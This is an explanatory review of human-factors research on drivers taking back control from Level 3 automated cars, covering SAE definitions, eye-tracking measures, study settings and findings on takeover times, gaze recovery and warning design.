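# Taking back control from a Level 3 automated car: what drivers do, how novice and experienced drivers look, and how to design the handover

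## What a Level 3 car asks of its driver

A Level 3 car can drive itself under set conditions, such as in a motorway traffic jam, and while it does so the driver may look away from the road. When the car reaches the limit of what it can handle, it gives a signal, and the driver must take back control, usually within seconds. Researchers call this a takeover. They have studied it mostly in driving simulators, less often on test tracks and public roads, and many of their findings rest on recordings of where drivers look.

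A driver on her way home might switch on the automated system when motorway traffic slows to a crawl. The system takes over steering, controlling speed and watching other vehicles, and she opens an article on the screen beside the wheel. Some time later, the queue reaches a crash that blocks her lane, and the system cannot get round it. A tone sounds and a message tells her to take the wheel within eight seconds. The crash scene comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), in which the engineering association SAE International defines the levels of driving automation. The reading and the eight seconds come from a simulator study, *Highly automated driving*, whose participants could read a text on a side screen until a visual alert and an audio prompt told them to press a pedal, turn the wheel or push a button.

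This scene illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The article is a non-driving task, meaning anything a driver does while the car drives. The tone and the message make up the takeover request, which SAE International calls a "request to intervene". The eight seconds are the time budget, the time from the request to the point where the system reaches its limit. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input, and it must be short enough to leave time for the manoeuvre within the budget. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, note that researchers generally detect that first input when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves past 10 per cent of its travel. However, Cao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards standardized metrics for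 measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, found steering thresholds from 0.25 to 10 degrees in published studies, so two laboratories can report different takeover times for the same steering movement.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the manufacturer designed the system to work. For the car in the example, these might be slow motorway traffic and fair weather, with clear lane markings and no roadworks. A crash scene is outside the domain. The boundary can be unclear in practice. SAE International describes a Level 3 system that needs visible lane lines and meets a short stretch where they have faded. The system continues by using a digital map or following the vehicle in front, and requests a takeover only when a later gap lasts too long. A driver who looked up at the faded lines could not tell from them alone whether a request was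 coming.

If the driver does not respond at all, the car usually slows down and stops by itself, which many engineers and regulators call a minimal risk manoeuvre. SAE International uses two separate terms. A "minimal risk condition" is a stable, stopped state, and at Level 3 the driver is responsible for deciding whether the car needs to reach it. A "failure mitigation strategy" is an automatic stop in the car's own path after the driver has ignored a request for a prolonged period. Stopping in a live motorway lane is better than driving into a crash, but worse than a competent human response.

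### Between Level 2 and Level 4

SAE International defines six levels, from 0 to 5, and sorts them by who does what. Three of them matter here.

| | Steering and speed | Watching the traffic | Coping when the system reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| Level 3 | System | System | Driver, on request |
| Level 4 | System | System | System |

Level 3 is the only level at which the driver may stop watching the road but may still have to take over. With a Level 2 system in the same traffic jam, the woman should not be reading, because the system might not detect the crash and she would have to notice it herself. With a Level 4 system, she could ignore the message, because the car would bring itself to a safe stop if she did not respond.

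The level describes the feature in use at that moment, not the vehicle. One car may offer Level 1 cruise control on the open road and a Level 3 function in traffic jams, so the driver's role can change during a single trip. The level also reflects the role the design assigns, regardless of what people actually do. Someone who reads a magazine while using a Level 2 system is still the driver and is neglecting that role. A feature that can pull onto an empty hard shoulder by itself, but cannot bring the car to safety where there is no shoulder, is still Level 3 rather than Level 4.

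The standard requires a Level 3 driver to be receptive, which is different from monitoring: a person can notice a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without having listened out for it. The driver in the jam need not check the road or the system, but she must be awake, in her seat, fit to drive and able to notice the request. She must also notice an obvious breakdown, even if the car gives no request. For example, SAE International expects her to feel a front tyre burst and pull the car hard to the left, and to act, but it does not expect her to notice that the glass has fallen out of a door mirror.

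Under SAE International's standard, a Level 3 system keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after the request to take over, but SAE does not specify how many. The standard classifies systems and sets no requirements for them. Regulators are responsible for binding deadlines.

### Leaving two jobs and taking both back

A person driving by hand controls the car while keeping track of the traffic. A small turn of the wheel changes what she sees, which prompts the next small turn. Engineers call this a control loop. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) describes three nested loops. Steering and braking happen over milliseconds to seconds, manoeuvres such as lane changes over seconds to minutes, and route-finding over minutes to hours.

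Their definitions of the driver's state have since become a common reference point:

- In the loop: in physical control of the vehicle and monitoring the driving situation.
- On the loop: without physical control, but still monitoring.
- Out of the loop: without physical control and not monitoring, or in physical control and not monitoring.

The last definition covers a driver who daydreams with both hands on the wheel as well as one who reads in a traffic jam. Merat and colleagues treat the states as regions on a continuum, so a car that steers itself but lets the driver feel its corrections through the wheel keeps her partly in the loop.

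Monitoring, in this scheme, requires situation awareness as well as eyes on the road. The psychologist Mica Endsley defined situation awareness in 1995 in three parts: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting how they will develop. For the driver at the crash scene, perception is seeing the wreck, the closed lane and a van in the mirror. Comprehension is realising that she has to change lanes and that the van is in the lane she needs. Projection is judging whether the gap in front of the van will still be there in three seconds. The system did all of this for her during the jam, but taking the wheel doesn't give her that understanding, so she has to rebuild it while she finds the pedals.

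*Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis by Lu (2020), cites experiments in which drivers grasped the wheel quickly while their situation awareness was still impaired. A short takeover time is therefore weak evidence that the takeover was safe.

Experiments with Level 2 systems, where the driver is supposed to be on the loop throughout, suggest that giving up the steering alone does some harm. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers began responding to hazards later with the automation on than when driving manually, and had less time left before a collision. One possible reason comes from *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving*, which found that drivers look further ahead along the road when the car steers. People who steer can predict from their own movements where the car is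 about to go, and the proposed explanation is that drivers look further ahead to make up for losing that signal. This is a hypothesis about eye movements, and the study does not show that the loss of prediction delays a takeover.

Louw (2017), in *The Human Factors of Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, took simulator drivers out of the loop to varying degrees. During short stretches of automated driving, he hid the road behind light or heavy fog on the screen and gave some drivers a task as well. He then cleared the view and left them to decide whether they needed to take control. The further out of the loop the drivers were, the more widely their gaze scattered, but these differences disappeared within three seconds of the view clearing. In critical events, the drivers who had been further out of the loop still took longer to resume control, though they handled the car no worse once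 they had it. Because the automated stretches were short, the experiment is weak evidence about drivers who have been reading for forty minutes.

Requiring the driver to watch the system, as Level 2 does, could avoid these problems, but people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails. Lu traces this finding through decades of research on vigilance. Level 3 replaces monitoring with a sudden return to driving, which may be no easier. Merat and colleagues leave open whether a driver can safely go from out of the loop to in the loop without first being on the loop. They suggest that in practice drivers may have to keep monitoring the system to stay receptive to its requests. If that is right, SAE International's definition of Level 3 requires too little of the driver before a request and too much after it.

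### What an eye tracker records

Much of the driver's job is visual, so researchers track the eyes. An eye tracker uses cameras, mounted on a pair of glasses or around the dashboard, to film the eyes and compute the direction of gaze, typically from the position of the pupil and the reflection of an infrared light on the cornea. It is first calibrated for each person. *Measuring Driver Perception* (Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee, 2020) used four cameras in a car, sampling 60 times a second. The device could be accurate to half a degree, but its typical accuracy after calibration was 1.2 degrees. At fifty metres, that error is about one metre, enough to confuse a cyclist with the car beside him. Accuracy gets worse when drivers turn their heads far to the side, so *Drivers’ Visual Search Behavior Toward Vulnerable Road Users at Junctions* recorded only whether a driver looked towards or away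 from an approaching vehicle, not whether the eyes landed on it.

The raw eye-movement record is a sequence of fixations, when the eyes rest on one place and take in information, and saccades, when they jump quickly to the next. Software needs a minimum duration for counting a rest as a fixation, and *Sequential Fixation Behavior in Road Marking Recognition* set it at 60 milliseconds. That study takes a longer fixation on a road marking as a sign that the driver is giving it more attention. *A Driver’s Physiology Sensor-Based Driving Risk Prediction Method for Lane-Changing Process* instead takes fixation duration as a sign of how hard the driver finds it to process the scene, and indirectly of fatigue. Both readings are plausible, and fixation duration alone is not enough to choose between them.

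Other measures summarise many fixations. The horizontal spread of search is the standard deviation of the fixations' left-to-right positions, which is small if a driver stares straight ahead and large if she scans from side to side. An area of interest is a region, such as a mirror or the speedometer, that the analyst marks out beforehand to add up the time the eyes spend there. *A Link Between Attentional Function, Effective Eye Movements, and Driving Ability* calculated the spread from fixations on the roadway only and counted mirrors and speedometer separately, so even constant mirror checks did not increase a driver's spread.

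Percent road centre is the share of time a driver looks at the road ahead. A computer can calculate it live, which makes it attractive for driver-monitoring systems. But it counts only gaze straight ahead, whatever is happening elsewhere. In the traffic jam, a driver who stares at the bumper in front scores well but may never see the van in her mirror.

Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues (2021), in *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research*, show how much the interpretation of a glance depends on how it is coded. In their example, a driver who intends to go straight on at an intersection glances right, and the driver's gaze lands on a cyclist who is riding away. Coding by direction records a glance away from the road ahead. Coding by target records a glance at a cyclist who has no bearing on the driver's route. Coding by purpose records a check for traffic from the right, which is what an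 attentive driver should do. Ahlström and colleagues prefer coding by purpose, although analysts must do it by hand, need to know the traffic rules and the driver's route, and have to guess at the driver's reasons.

The main limitation of eye tracking, under any coding scheme, is that it measures where drivers look, not what they understand. Stapel and colleagues had thirteen men drive a car by hand through 91 left turns at busy intersections in Delft. After each turn, the men parked and picked out the road users they had just met from a set of photographs that included decoys. They had looked directly at 72.8 per cent of the road users that mattered for the turn, but recognised only 36.1 per cent. They also recognised 18 per cent of the road users who had never come within 10 degrees of their line of sight, presumably from peripheral vision. They saw the photographs about a minute after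 the turn, so they must have forgotten some road users they had noticed, but the study could not measure how many.

That doubt applies less to the test-track study *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), because its drivers crashed. They supervised a highly reliable Level 2 system for half an hour behind another car, which then swerved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag in the lane. Although reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, 21 of 76 hit the object while looking at it. They saw it but, according to the paper, did not understand that they had to act. Level 3 drivers do not have to supervise, so the crash rate does not apply to Level 3 takeovers, but drivers in those takeovers can probably also see a hazard and fail to act.

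### Simulator, test track and public road

An experiment's setting limits what it can establish. Simulators range from a desktop screen to a cabin on a moving platform. The one in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* had three curved displays that filled about 145 degrees of the driver's view. A simulator can safely present every participant with the same crash at the same distance, with the same van in the mirror, so it is the best place to test whether one kind of request works better than another. It is less suited to measuring how many seconds a real driver needs, because drivers may underestimate their speed in a virtual scene, and they know they cannot be hurt.

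A direct comparison suggests that the error can be large. The psychologists Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton timed unhurried changes of control in a simulator, then repeated the test on the road with a matched group of drivers. *A toolbox for automated driving on the STISIM driving simulator* reports that the drivers on the road were about 30 per cent faster. Liang and colleagues also find that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. Because none of Eriksson and Stanton's changes of control was urgent, the 30 per cent figure can't be used to correct simulator times for the crash scene.

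A test track adds a real car, with real weight and braking, and lets the experimenter stage a hazard such as the garbage bag, but it leaves out ordinary traffic. Participants also know they are in a test and may be readier for something odd to happen than a commuter would be, which makes the 21 crashes more striking.

On public roads, researchers often use the Wizard of Oz method, in which a person secretly drives while the participant believes the car is driving itself. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, the test car was a Volvo XC90 with a second steering wheel and pedals in the middle of the back seat, out of the participant's view. The secret driver's head and shoulders were visible, so the experimenters explained that this person supervised the automation and would step in only if necessary. Participants handed over control by pressing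 two buttons on the steering wheel, and received a takeover request when the car approached the limits of its domain, for example when leaving the highway.

This method exposes drivers to real traffic and real consequences without a finished automated car. But a human driver cannot match a machine's precision. *Do you trust me?* tried to reduce the problem by leaving speed to the car's adaptive cruise control and using the same wizard for every participant, and conceded that the imitation may still have slipped at times. The cover story could also affect participants, who have some reason to relax if they think a safety supervisor is sitting behind them. Because researchers cannot responsibly stage a crash on a public motorway, handovers in these studies tend to be planned, such as for an approaching exit, while sudden ones come from simulators and test tracks.

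## What drivers do between the request and steady manual driving

A takeover is a chain of actions, and the first steering or braking input comes near the end of it. Before that, the driver has to notice the request, look up, get her hands and feet ready and work out what the traffic is doing. Afterwards she has to settle the car. For the woman reading in the traffic jam, with a crash blocking her lane and a van in the mirror, an orderly takeover would run like this:

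1. She notices the tone and recognises it as a request to take over.
2. She stops reading and puts down anything she is holding.
3. She looks up, either at the message or at the road.
4. She puts her hands on the wheel and a foot on the pedals.
5. She checks her mirrors and finds the van.
6. She decides whether to stop behind the crash or move into the next lane.
7. She steers or brakes for the first time.
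8. She settles the car in its lane at a suitable speed.

*The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022), a doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, divides the driver's response into response preparation, which lasts until the driver starts to intervene by hand, and the intervention and stabilisation that follow. Cameras can time most of the preparation, such as the first glance up or the moment the hands reach the wheel, but researchers have to use the driver's later actions to infer when the driver recognised the request, understood the traffic and reached a decision.

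The design of the car also affects this sequence. In most simulator experiments, the first turn of the wheel or press of the brake switches the automation off, so taking over and avoiding a hazard can be a single movement. In the Volvo test cars that Pipkorn used, the driver had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds to take over. This makes an accidental takeover unlikely, but it also lets a driver accept responsibility for the car before deciding what to do.

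### The order of the steps on a public road

The most realistic evidence on the order of the steps comes from the Wizard of Oz study on public roads in Gothenburg, in which a person secretly drove a Volvo from the back seat. The 30 participants each drove two laps of a 30-kilometre route with speed limits of 70 and 80 kilometres an hour. On each lap the car appeared to drive itself twice, for four to six minutes at a time, and participants could use a phone, a magazine or anything else they had brought. Every automated stretch ended with a tone, the words "Autopilot ending" in the instrument cluster, and a red bar that shrank over the six seconds they had to respond.

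Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues (2023) timed drivers' responses in *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*. At 38 per cent of the requests, the driver was already looking at the road. At most of the others, the driver was looking at a non-driving task. Regardless of where they had been looking, drivers began 72 per cent of their responses by looking at the instrument cluster, before they put their hands on the wheel and a foot on the accelerator and switched the automation off. Otherwise, the order and timing of the responses varied between drivers, but all of them had control within ten seconds.

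Drivers who were looking at a non-driving task when the tone sounded generally reached every step later than drivers who were looking at the road, so time lost in leaving the task delays everything that follows. Where drivers were looking at the time of the request was also more strongly associated with their response than how many requests they had already practised.

Within ten seconds of a request, all the drivers had a foot on the accelerator, but they had put a foot on the brake after only 7 per cent of requests. That is sensible on a clear road, where the driver expects to keep the same speed. A driver approaching a crash would need the brake, but a message such as "Autopilot ending" does not give the reason for the takeover.

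Drivers can reach for the wheel while reading the message, and move a foot towards the pedals while looking up. But Pipkorn cites evidence that people cannot move their eyes to one place while attending to another, so drivers have to read the message, find the crash and check the mirror one after another. Their hands can easily be ready before they have finished looking. About 5 per cent of the drivers in the Gothenburg experiment switched the automation off without having looked at the road ahead.

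### Where the eyes go

*Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* tracks where the same 30 drivers looked during the takeover. The researchers checked ten frames of video per second of each driver's face, from 30 seconds before each request to 30 seconds after it. In each frame, they recorded whether the driver was looking at the road, a mirror, the instrument cluster, the centre screen, a non-driving task or somewhere else. For comparison, the drivers had also driven the same road manually, alone and without driver assistance.

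| Period | Gaze on the road ahead |
|---|---|
| Manual drive on the same road | 75% |
| Last 30 seconds of automated driving | 41% |
| Moment of the request | 37% |
| One second after the request | 8% |
| First 6 seconds after the request, as a whole | 34% |
| 15 to 30 seconds after the request | 71% |

The figures for whole periods are medians of percent road centre, and the figures for single moments are shares of all the drivers' gaze at that moment.

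The low figure during automation is to be expected, because the drivers were allowed to look away. Seven per cent of their glances off the road lasted longer than 20 seconds, and the longest lasted about five minutes, almost a whole automated stretch. When the same people drove by hand, no glance away lasted more than 3.6 seconds.

The drop from 37 to 8 per cent is more surprising. Most of the drivers who were watching the road when the tone sounded must have looked away from it within a second, presumably because of the request. They looked down at the instrument cluster to read the message, and after three-quarters of the requests drivers glanced at the cluster at least twice in the first six seconds. Earlier studies recorded only how soon drivers first looked at the road, which was typically within two seconds in simulators and about three on a test track. That measure makes the recovery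 look quicker than it is, because drivers may look straight back down.

From about six seconds after the request, drivers looked less at the cluster and more at the road, and by about 15 seconds their gaze had returned to normal. In the last 15 seconds of the recording, the median was 71.3 per cent, against 71.4 per cent for a manual stretch of the same length. The researchers chose the 15-second boundary by inspecting a plot, so it is approximate and describes the group. Individual drivers differed widely in how much they looked away during automation.

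In this experiment, drivers' inattention to the road did no harm for the first few seconds, because the car kept driving until they pressed the buttons. The danger began after that. All the drivers had pressed the buttons within ten seconds, but their gaze took about 15 seconds to recover. In between, they were responsible for the car while watching the road less than they normally would. A driver may therefore be holding the wheel, with a foot on the accelerator and the automation off, before she knows what is ahead. Takeover times, which average under three seconds in published experiments, do not measure how long drivers take to start watching the road normally again.

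Practice made little difference to how much drivers watched the road after the request. In the first six seconds, they looked at the road 35 to 37 per cent of the time, whether it was their first request or their fourth. They looked at the road somewhat more before the first request than before later ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. All four requests came within about an hour, so the experiment does not show what weeks of use would do. The researchers point out that longer use could have opposing effects. Drivers may watch the road less as they come to trust the system, but they may also learn what the tone means and stop reading the message.

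The participants all worked for Volvo Cars. None was a test driver or worked directly on developing automated driving, but 83 per cent regularly used adaptive cruise control, and they may have been more at ease with the technology than the general public. They also believed that a safety supervisor sat behind them, which could explain some of the very long glances away. The instrument cluster shows the car's speed as well as the message, so some of the later glances at it were probably ordinary speed checks. The takeovers were routine, so the experiment cannot show whether drivers would look up sooner if they could see a crash ahead or would still read the message first.

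Drivers seem to glance down even when they have no other task to leave. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, recorded the eyes of 34 drivers in a French simulator who had no non-driving task. The drivers looked at the road and the car's displays while a Level 3 system drove them through country roads, roadworks and a motorway jam, and repeatedly prompted them to take control. Messages about the automation appeared on a tablet. In the statistical model, the share of time drivers spent looking at the tablet was about nine times as large during a takeover as during manual driving, and the share spent looking through the windscreen was about a quarter smaller. They also looked at the central mirror between three and four times as much as in manual driving, which suggests that drivers actually do check their mirrors during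 a takeover. The windscreen category included the landscape as well as the road, so these results cannot be compared directly with the Gothenburg percentages.

Automation alone changes drivers' gaze much less when they must keep watching the road. In *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving*, participants kept their hands on the wheel, ready to take over, while a simulated car steered round simple bends. They looked about 2.2 seconds ahead along the road, compared with 2.0 seconds when they steered themselves, and their eyes followed points along the road in much the same way. In a 2014 simulator experiment by Merat and colleagues, which Pipkorn reviews, drivers were supposed to watch the road throughout. When the takeover request came at fixed intervals, their percent road centre was about 70 per cent within about ten seconds of taking over. When the request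 came because they had looked away for ten seconds or more, the figure was 58 per cent at the same stage and took 15 to 20 seconds to reach 80 per cent. The slow recovery in Gothenburg therefore seems to result from both the freedom to look away beforehand and the message that draws drivers' eyes down afterwards.

### Taking control and avoiding a crash

The Gothenburg drivers met no hazard, so their results can't show whether a late look at the road leads to a late reaction. Louw, Markkula and colleagues (2017), in *Coming Back into the Loop*, tested this with 75 drivers, all licensed for at least three years, in a moving-base simulator at the University of Leeds. They used the fog method that Louw also describes in his thesis. During automation, 15 drivers had a clear view of the road, and another 15 had the same view but had to repeat aloud the last number they heard. The other three groups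 saw the road through light fog, saw nothing through heavy fog, or answered quiz questions projected over heavy fog.

Each spell of fog or number-repeating lasted 100 seconds while the car travelled at 70 miles an hour on a motorway. Then the view cleared and, instead of a takeover request, a yellow symbol flashed to warn drivers that the system was uncertain. In two of the six events in each drive, the car in front braked hard three seconds later, and the driver had another three seconds to act before a collision.

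Louw and colleagues measured two times, both starting when the view cleared. The first ended when the driver switched the automation off by pressing a button, turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake. The second ended when the driver began steering or braking in a way that was clearly meant to avoid the crash. They needed the second measure because drivers often touched the wheel or pressed the brake without going on to avoid anything, and a computer that counts any movement past a threshold as a takeover would include these actions.

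| What drivers saw and did during automation | Automation off | Start of avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 3.70 s | 4.95 s |
| Clear view, repeating numbers | 4.11 s | 4.93 s |
| Light fog | 4.13 s | 4.68 s |
| Heavy fog and quiz | 4.39 s | 4.96 s |
| Heavy fog | 4.53 s | 5.10 s |

Drivers who had seen less of the road took control later, a statistically significant difference, but they began to avoid the crash at about the same time as the others. On average, drivers with a clear view started to avoid the car in front 1.25 seconds after taking control, compared with 0.57 seconds for drivers in heavy fog. Drivers with a clear view were also the most likely to take control before the car in front braked, which suggests that they were anticipating trouble.

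Louw and colleagues attribute the shared timing to what drivers saw. As a car in front brakes, its image grows on the driver's retina, and drivers seem to react to how fast it grows. They measure this as the closing speed divided by the gap, which is the inverse of the time to collision. Closing at 10 metres a second on a car 50 metres away gives 0.2 per second, and at 33 metres it gives 0.3, or about 3.3 seconds to impact. Most drivers in every group began to act while the value was below 0.3, and the later they acted, the more sharply they braked or steered. People respond the same way when driving manually.

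Louw and colleagues could analyse 124 takeovers, 16 of which ended in a collision. In all 16, the driver began to act only after the urgency had passed 0.3, and then only braked. Some drivers who reacted just as late avoided a collision by steering, or by braking and then steering, because a driver can still steer around an obstacle after it is too late to stop behind it. All the collisions happened in the first of each driver's two emergencies. The researchers conclude that designers should aim for early avoidance rather than short takeover times, since a long takeover time did not predict a crash.

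Their evidence is good on the difference between taking control and using it, but weaker on how much harm looking away does. Every driver had three seconds to catch up on the scene after the view cleared and before the car in front braked. The woman in the jam may not have that time, because her hazard is already there when the tone sounds. Apart from the fog, the groups also differed in age and driving experience. Drivers who did the quiz were 29 on average and had held a licence for about ten years, while those in the other two fog groups averaged 38 or 39 and had held one for almost 20 years. A collision alarm and the brake lights of the car in front also gave every group a cue that did not depend on what they had seen earlier.

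Louw and colleagues cite work by Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, in which non-driving tasks did not delay the hands' return to the wheel but slightly delayed the driver's intervention, the reverse of the Leeds result. They also cite a comparison by Blommer and colleagues, in which drivers were slower to take avoiding action after automation than when driving manually. All the drivers in the Leeds experiment had just come out of automation, so the lack of difference between groups does not mean that automation had no adverse effect on them.

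### Lost time or lost understanding

Drivers may react late or harshly after a takeover because they didn't understand the scene, or because they spent the available seconds putting down a phone and finding the wheel. Many simulator experiments can't distinguish these causes because the request comes at the moment the hazard appears. A person driving by hand can respond to the hazard at once, while a driver coming out of automation has to prepare first. Pipkorn calls this delay the "preparation-action time consequence" and argues that it may account for much of the poor driving that earlier studies attributed to automation.

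Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time!*, tested the idea on a track by giving drivers time to prepare before the hazard appeared. They reused the hazard from the Level 2 study in which 21 of 76 drivers crashed, with an inflatable car as the stationary object. After 30 minutes of driving, 17 drivers received a takeover request nine seconds from the object, and 16 received it at 18 seconds. Another 15 drove with adaptive cruise control and steered throughout. The car in front moved aside when the driver was about three seconds from the object, leaving roughly six or 15 seconds for the preparatory steps.

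No drivers crashed. Drivers with the early request had twice as long as those with the late request, but both groups took similar times to look at the display, look forward, end their non-driving task, put their hands on the wheel and switch the automation off. Drivers with the early request used the extra time to brake earlier, in some cases before the car in front had moved aside. They may have been cautious, or they may have seen the obstacle, which came briefly into view on a bend about 11 seconds before they would reach it. Most of them had probably taken control by then. Drivers with the late request responded slightly later than those with cruise control, and drivers with the early request responded earliest.

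A takeover request also resolves the confusion that made the Level 2 drivers crash. They had expected the car to deal with the object, whereas the drivers in the track experiment knew after the request that they had to do it themselves. However, the request gave them both information and time, and the experiment did not separate the effects of the two.

In a second track experiment, from Pipkorn's thesis, 17 drivers steered through a set of cones laid out as roadworks. They did this once while driving manually, once after a short spell of automation and once after 14 minutes of it. The car in front revealed the cones five or six seconds after the request to take over. All the drivers got through without hitting any cones, at speeds and with accelerations close to those of their manual drive, but they had already met the cones in that drive and knew what to expect. After the longer spell of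 automation, four drivers needed a second attempt to switch it off, possibly because they had forgotten how.

These experiments support the view that lost time explains much of the problem, at least when the system can foresee the hazard, but they do not show that lost understanding is harmless. Pipkorn notes that the drivers had nine to 18 seconds, while simulator experiments typically allow seven or fewer, so the effect of a longer warning cannot be fully separated from the effect of issuing it before the hazard appears. Drivers also had much less to understand on the track than on a busy motorway, because they had one obstacle to find and no vehicle behind them.

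### Settling the car

After taking back control, a driver still has to hold the lane, choose a speed and take account of the vehicles around her. Pampel, Large and colleagues studied this final step at the University of Nottingham in *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*. Sixteen experienced drivers sat in an Audi inside a curved screen while the simulated car followed a motorway jam at 40 miles an hour. A countdown then warned them that they would get control back in either five seconds, as if the lane markings had suddenly disappeared, or 50 seconds, as if the car were approaching a known exit. Each driver received each warning twice, once while playing Tetris on a tablet and once without a game.

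Unlike in a real car, drivers could not take over before the countdown ended. This let the researchers compare the two warning lengths directly, without drivers choosing their own moment. Just before the countdown ended, the surrounding traffic cleared, so the right response was to speed up. The researchers then recorded the next 60 seconds in five-second blocks.

Drivers sped up sooner after the long warning. They averaged 63.9 miles an hour over the minute, against 60.7 after the short warning, and the gap had narrowed by the end. Pampel and colleagues take this as a sign that the long warning gave drivers time to understand the traffic and plan. The inference is reasonable, but they did not test what the drivers knew. Going faster is a sign of understanding only because the road was clear, and a driver who had misjudged the scene could have accelerated just as readily.

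Drivers who had not been playing the game wandered most in their lane during the first five seconds of manual driving and then steadied, though after the short warning some settling continued until about 25 seconds. Surprisingly, drivers who had been playing showed no clear settling period. The researchers suggest that the game kept them alert, or that the drivers without a game had been turning the wheel to try to take over before the countdown ended. The difference may not be real, because the tests examined each condition separately and a comparison of lane-keeping over the whole minute found no significant difference between conditions.

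The length of the warning made no significant difference to percent road centre, the horizontal spread of search or the length of fixations. This does not necessarily conflict with the slow recovery of gaze in Gothenburg, because the Nottingham team calculated each measure over a window of 20 seconds, ten before and ten after each point, which would blur a dip that lasts only a few seconds. They also found that drivers looked at the takeover display most often in the first five seconds after getting control, which fits the Gothenburg result.

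How long drivers take to return to steady manual driving depends on the measure. Pampel and colleagues cite an earlier simulator study in which drivers needed up to 40 seconds to stabilise their control of the car. Steering seems to recover faster on real roads. Pipkorn cites experiments on German motorways and in congested traffic in San Francisco, in which drivers soon held their lane and moved the wheel much as they did in ordinary manual driving. The San Francisco drivers had no prior training with the system and took considerably longer to take over. If steering returns to normal in a few seconds and gaze takes about 15, a driver may hold the lane well while still catching up on the traffic.

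Automation may also affect where drivers look after they have resumed control. Deniel, Schnebelen and colleagues (2023) varied how much physical work participants did in a driving simulator, from full manual control to modes that left their hands and feet idle. The participants then took over, without urgency, to pass the scene of a collision. The less physical work they had been doing, the more their gaze differed from that of manual driving, both while the automation was on and while they prepared to take over. Once they had control, most gaze measures returned to their starting values. After the modes with the least physical involvement, however, drivers still looked differently at the parts of the scene that they use for fine steering corrections.

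## How long drivers need and how much warning to give

The woman reading in the traffic jam has eight seconds after the tone before she reaches the crash blocking her lane. In that time she has to start steering or braking on purpose, then stop or change lanes. Researchers have measured how long drivers take to start steering or braking in more than a hundred experiments. They have studied the time needed to then stop or change lanes far less, although it accounts for more than half of most warning times they recommend.

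### When the clock starts and stops

The ISO technical report 21959 defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the start of manual driving. According to a review by Liang and colleagues, researchers interpret the end point in two ways. Some measure until the driver is physically ready, for example when her hands return to the wheel or she presses the button that ends the automation. Others measure until the first input meant to control the car, which they usually detect with the thresholds of 2 degrees and 10 per cent. Liang and colleagues use the second definition because getting ready is largely a reflex. In two earlier studies, the time drivers took to get their hands and feet into place changed little from one situation to another. Measuring only until the driver is ready therefore gives a shorter and steadier number, but it misses most of the difference between an easy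 takeover and a hard one.

The measured takeover time also depends on which pedals the researcher counts. The Gothenburg drivers, for example, mostly pressed the accelerator rather than the brake. If only steering and braking count, a driver who keeps her speed on a straight road may have been in control for some time before the researcher records a takeover. Some experiments therefore also count pressing the accelerator past 10 per cent.

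Take-over time has a clear starting point only if the request and the hazard appear together. In one experiment, drivers could see the obstacle three seconds before the request, so some of them could take over before the request came. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) left out studies of this kind because nobody can tell whether the drivers were responding to the request or the hazard.

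Published averages also leave some drivers out. Zhang and colleagues note that people who never respond have no takeover time, so omitting them makes the mean look shorter. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, recorded 513 takeovers in a simulator and discarded 16 because the driver had either taken control too early or forgotten to press the button that switched to manual driving. Excluding these takeovers is reasonable for measuring an interval, but the resulting average omits drivers who forget the button, and on a real road they could crash.

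### What makes a takeover faster or slower

Zhang and colleagues carried out the largest synthesis of takeover times, a meta-analysis of 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 mean takeover times, one for each experimental condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Nearly all the experiments took place in simulators, and only five used a real car. The studies covered Level 2 systems as well as higher levels, and in some of them drivers got no request to take over and had to notice the hazard themselves.

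Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways. They first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as drivers with and without a task, which gives the best evidence of cause and effect. They then correlated the features of all 520 conditions with the takeover times. Finally, they fitted a statistical model that combined both kinds of information and estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. The model starts from a typical condition, in which a driver using Level 3 or higher automation has a visual task on a fixed device, hears an urgent request and has no other road users to consider. The estimated takeover time in this condition is 2.15 seconds.

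| Change in condition | Average effect in paired comparisons | Effect in the combined model |
|---|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s | +1.28 s (low instead of high urgency) |
| Device held in the hand | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | not included |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Visual task, hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Request the driver can anticipate | −0.54 s | not included |
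| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | not included |
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | −0.51 s (sound added) |
| Vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | −0.35 s (vibration added) |

The paired figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, sound and vibration each come from five studies or fewer, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Their direction is more reliable, especially where both methods agree.

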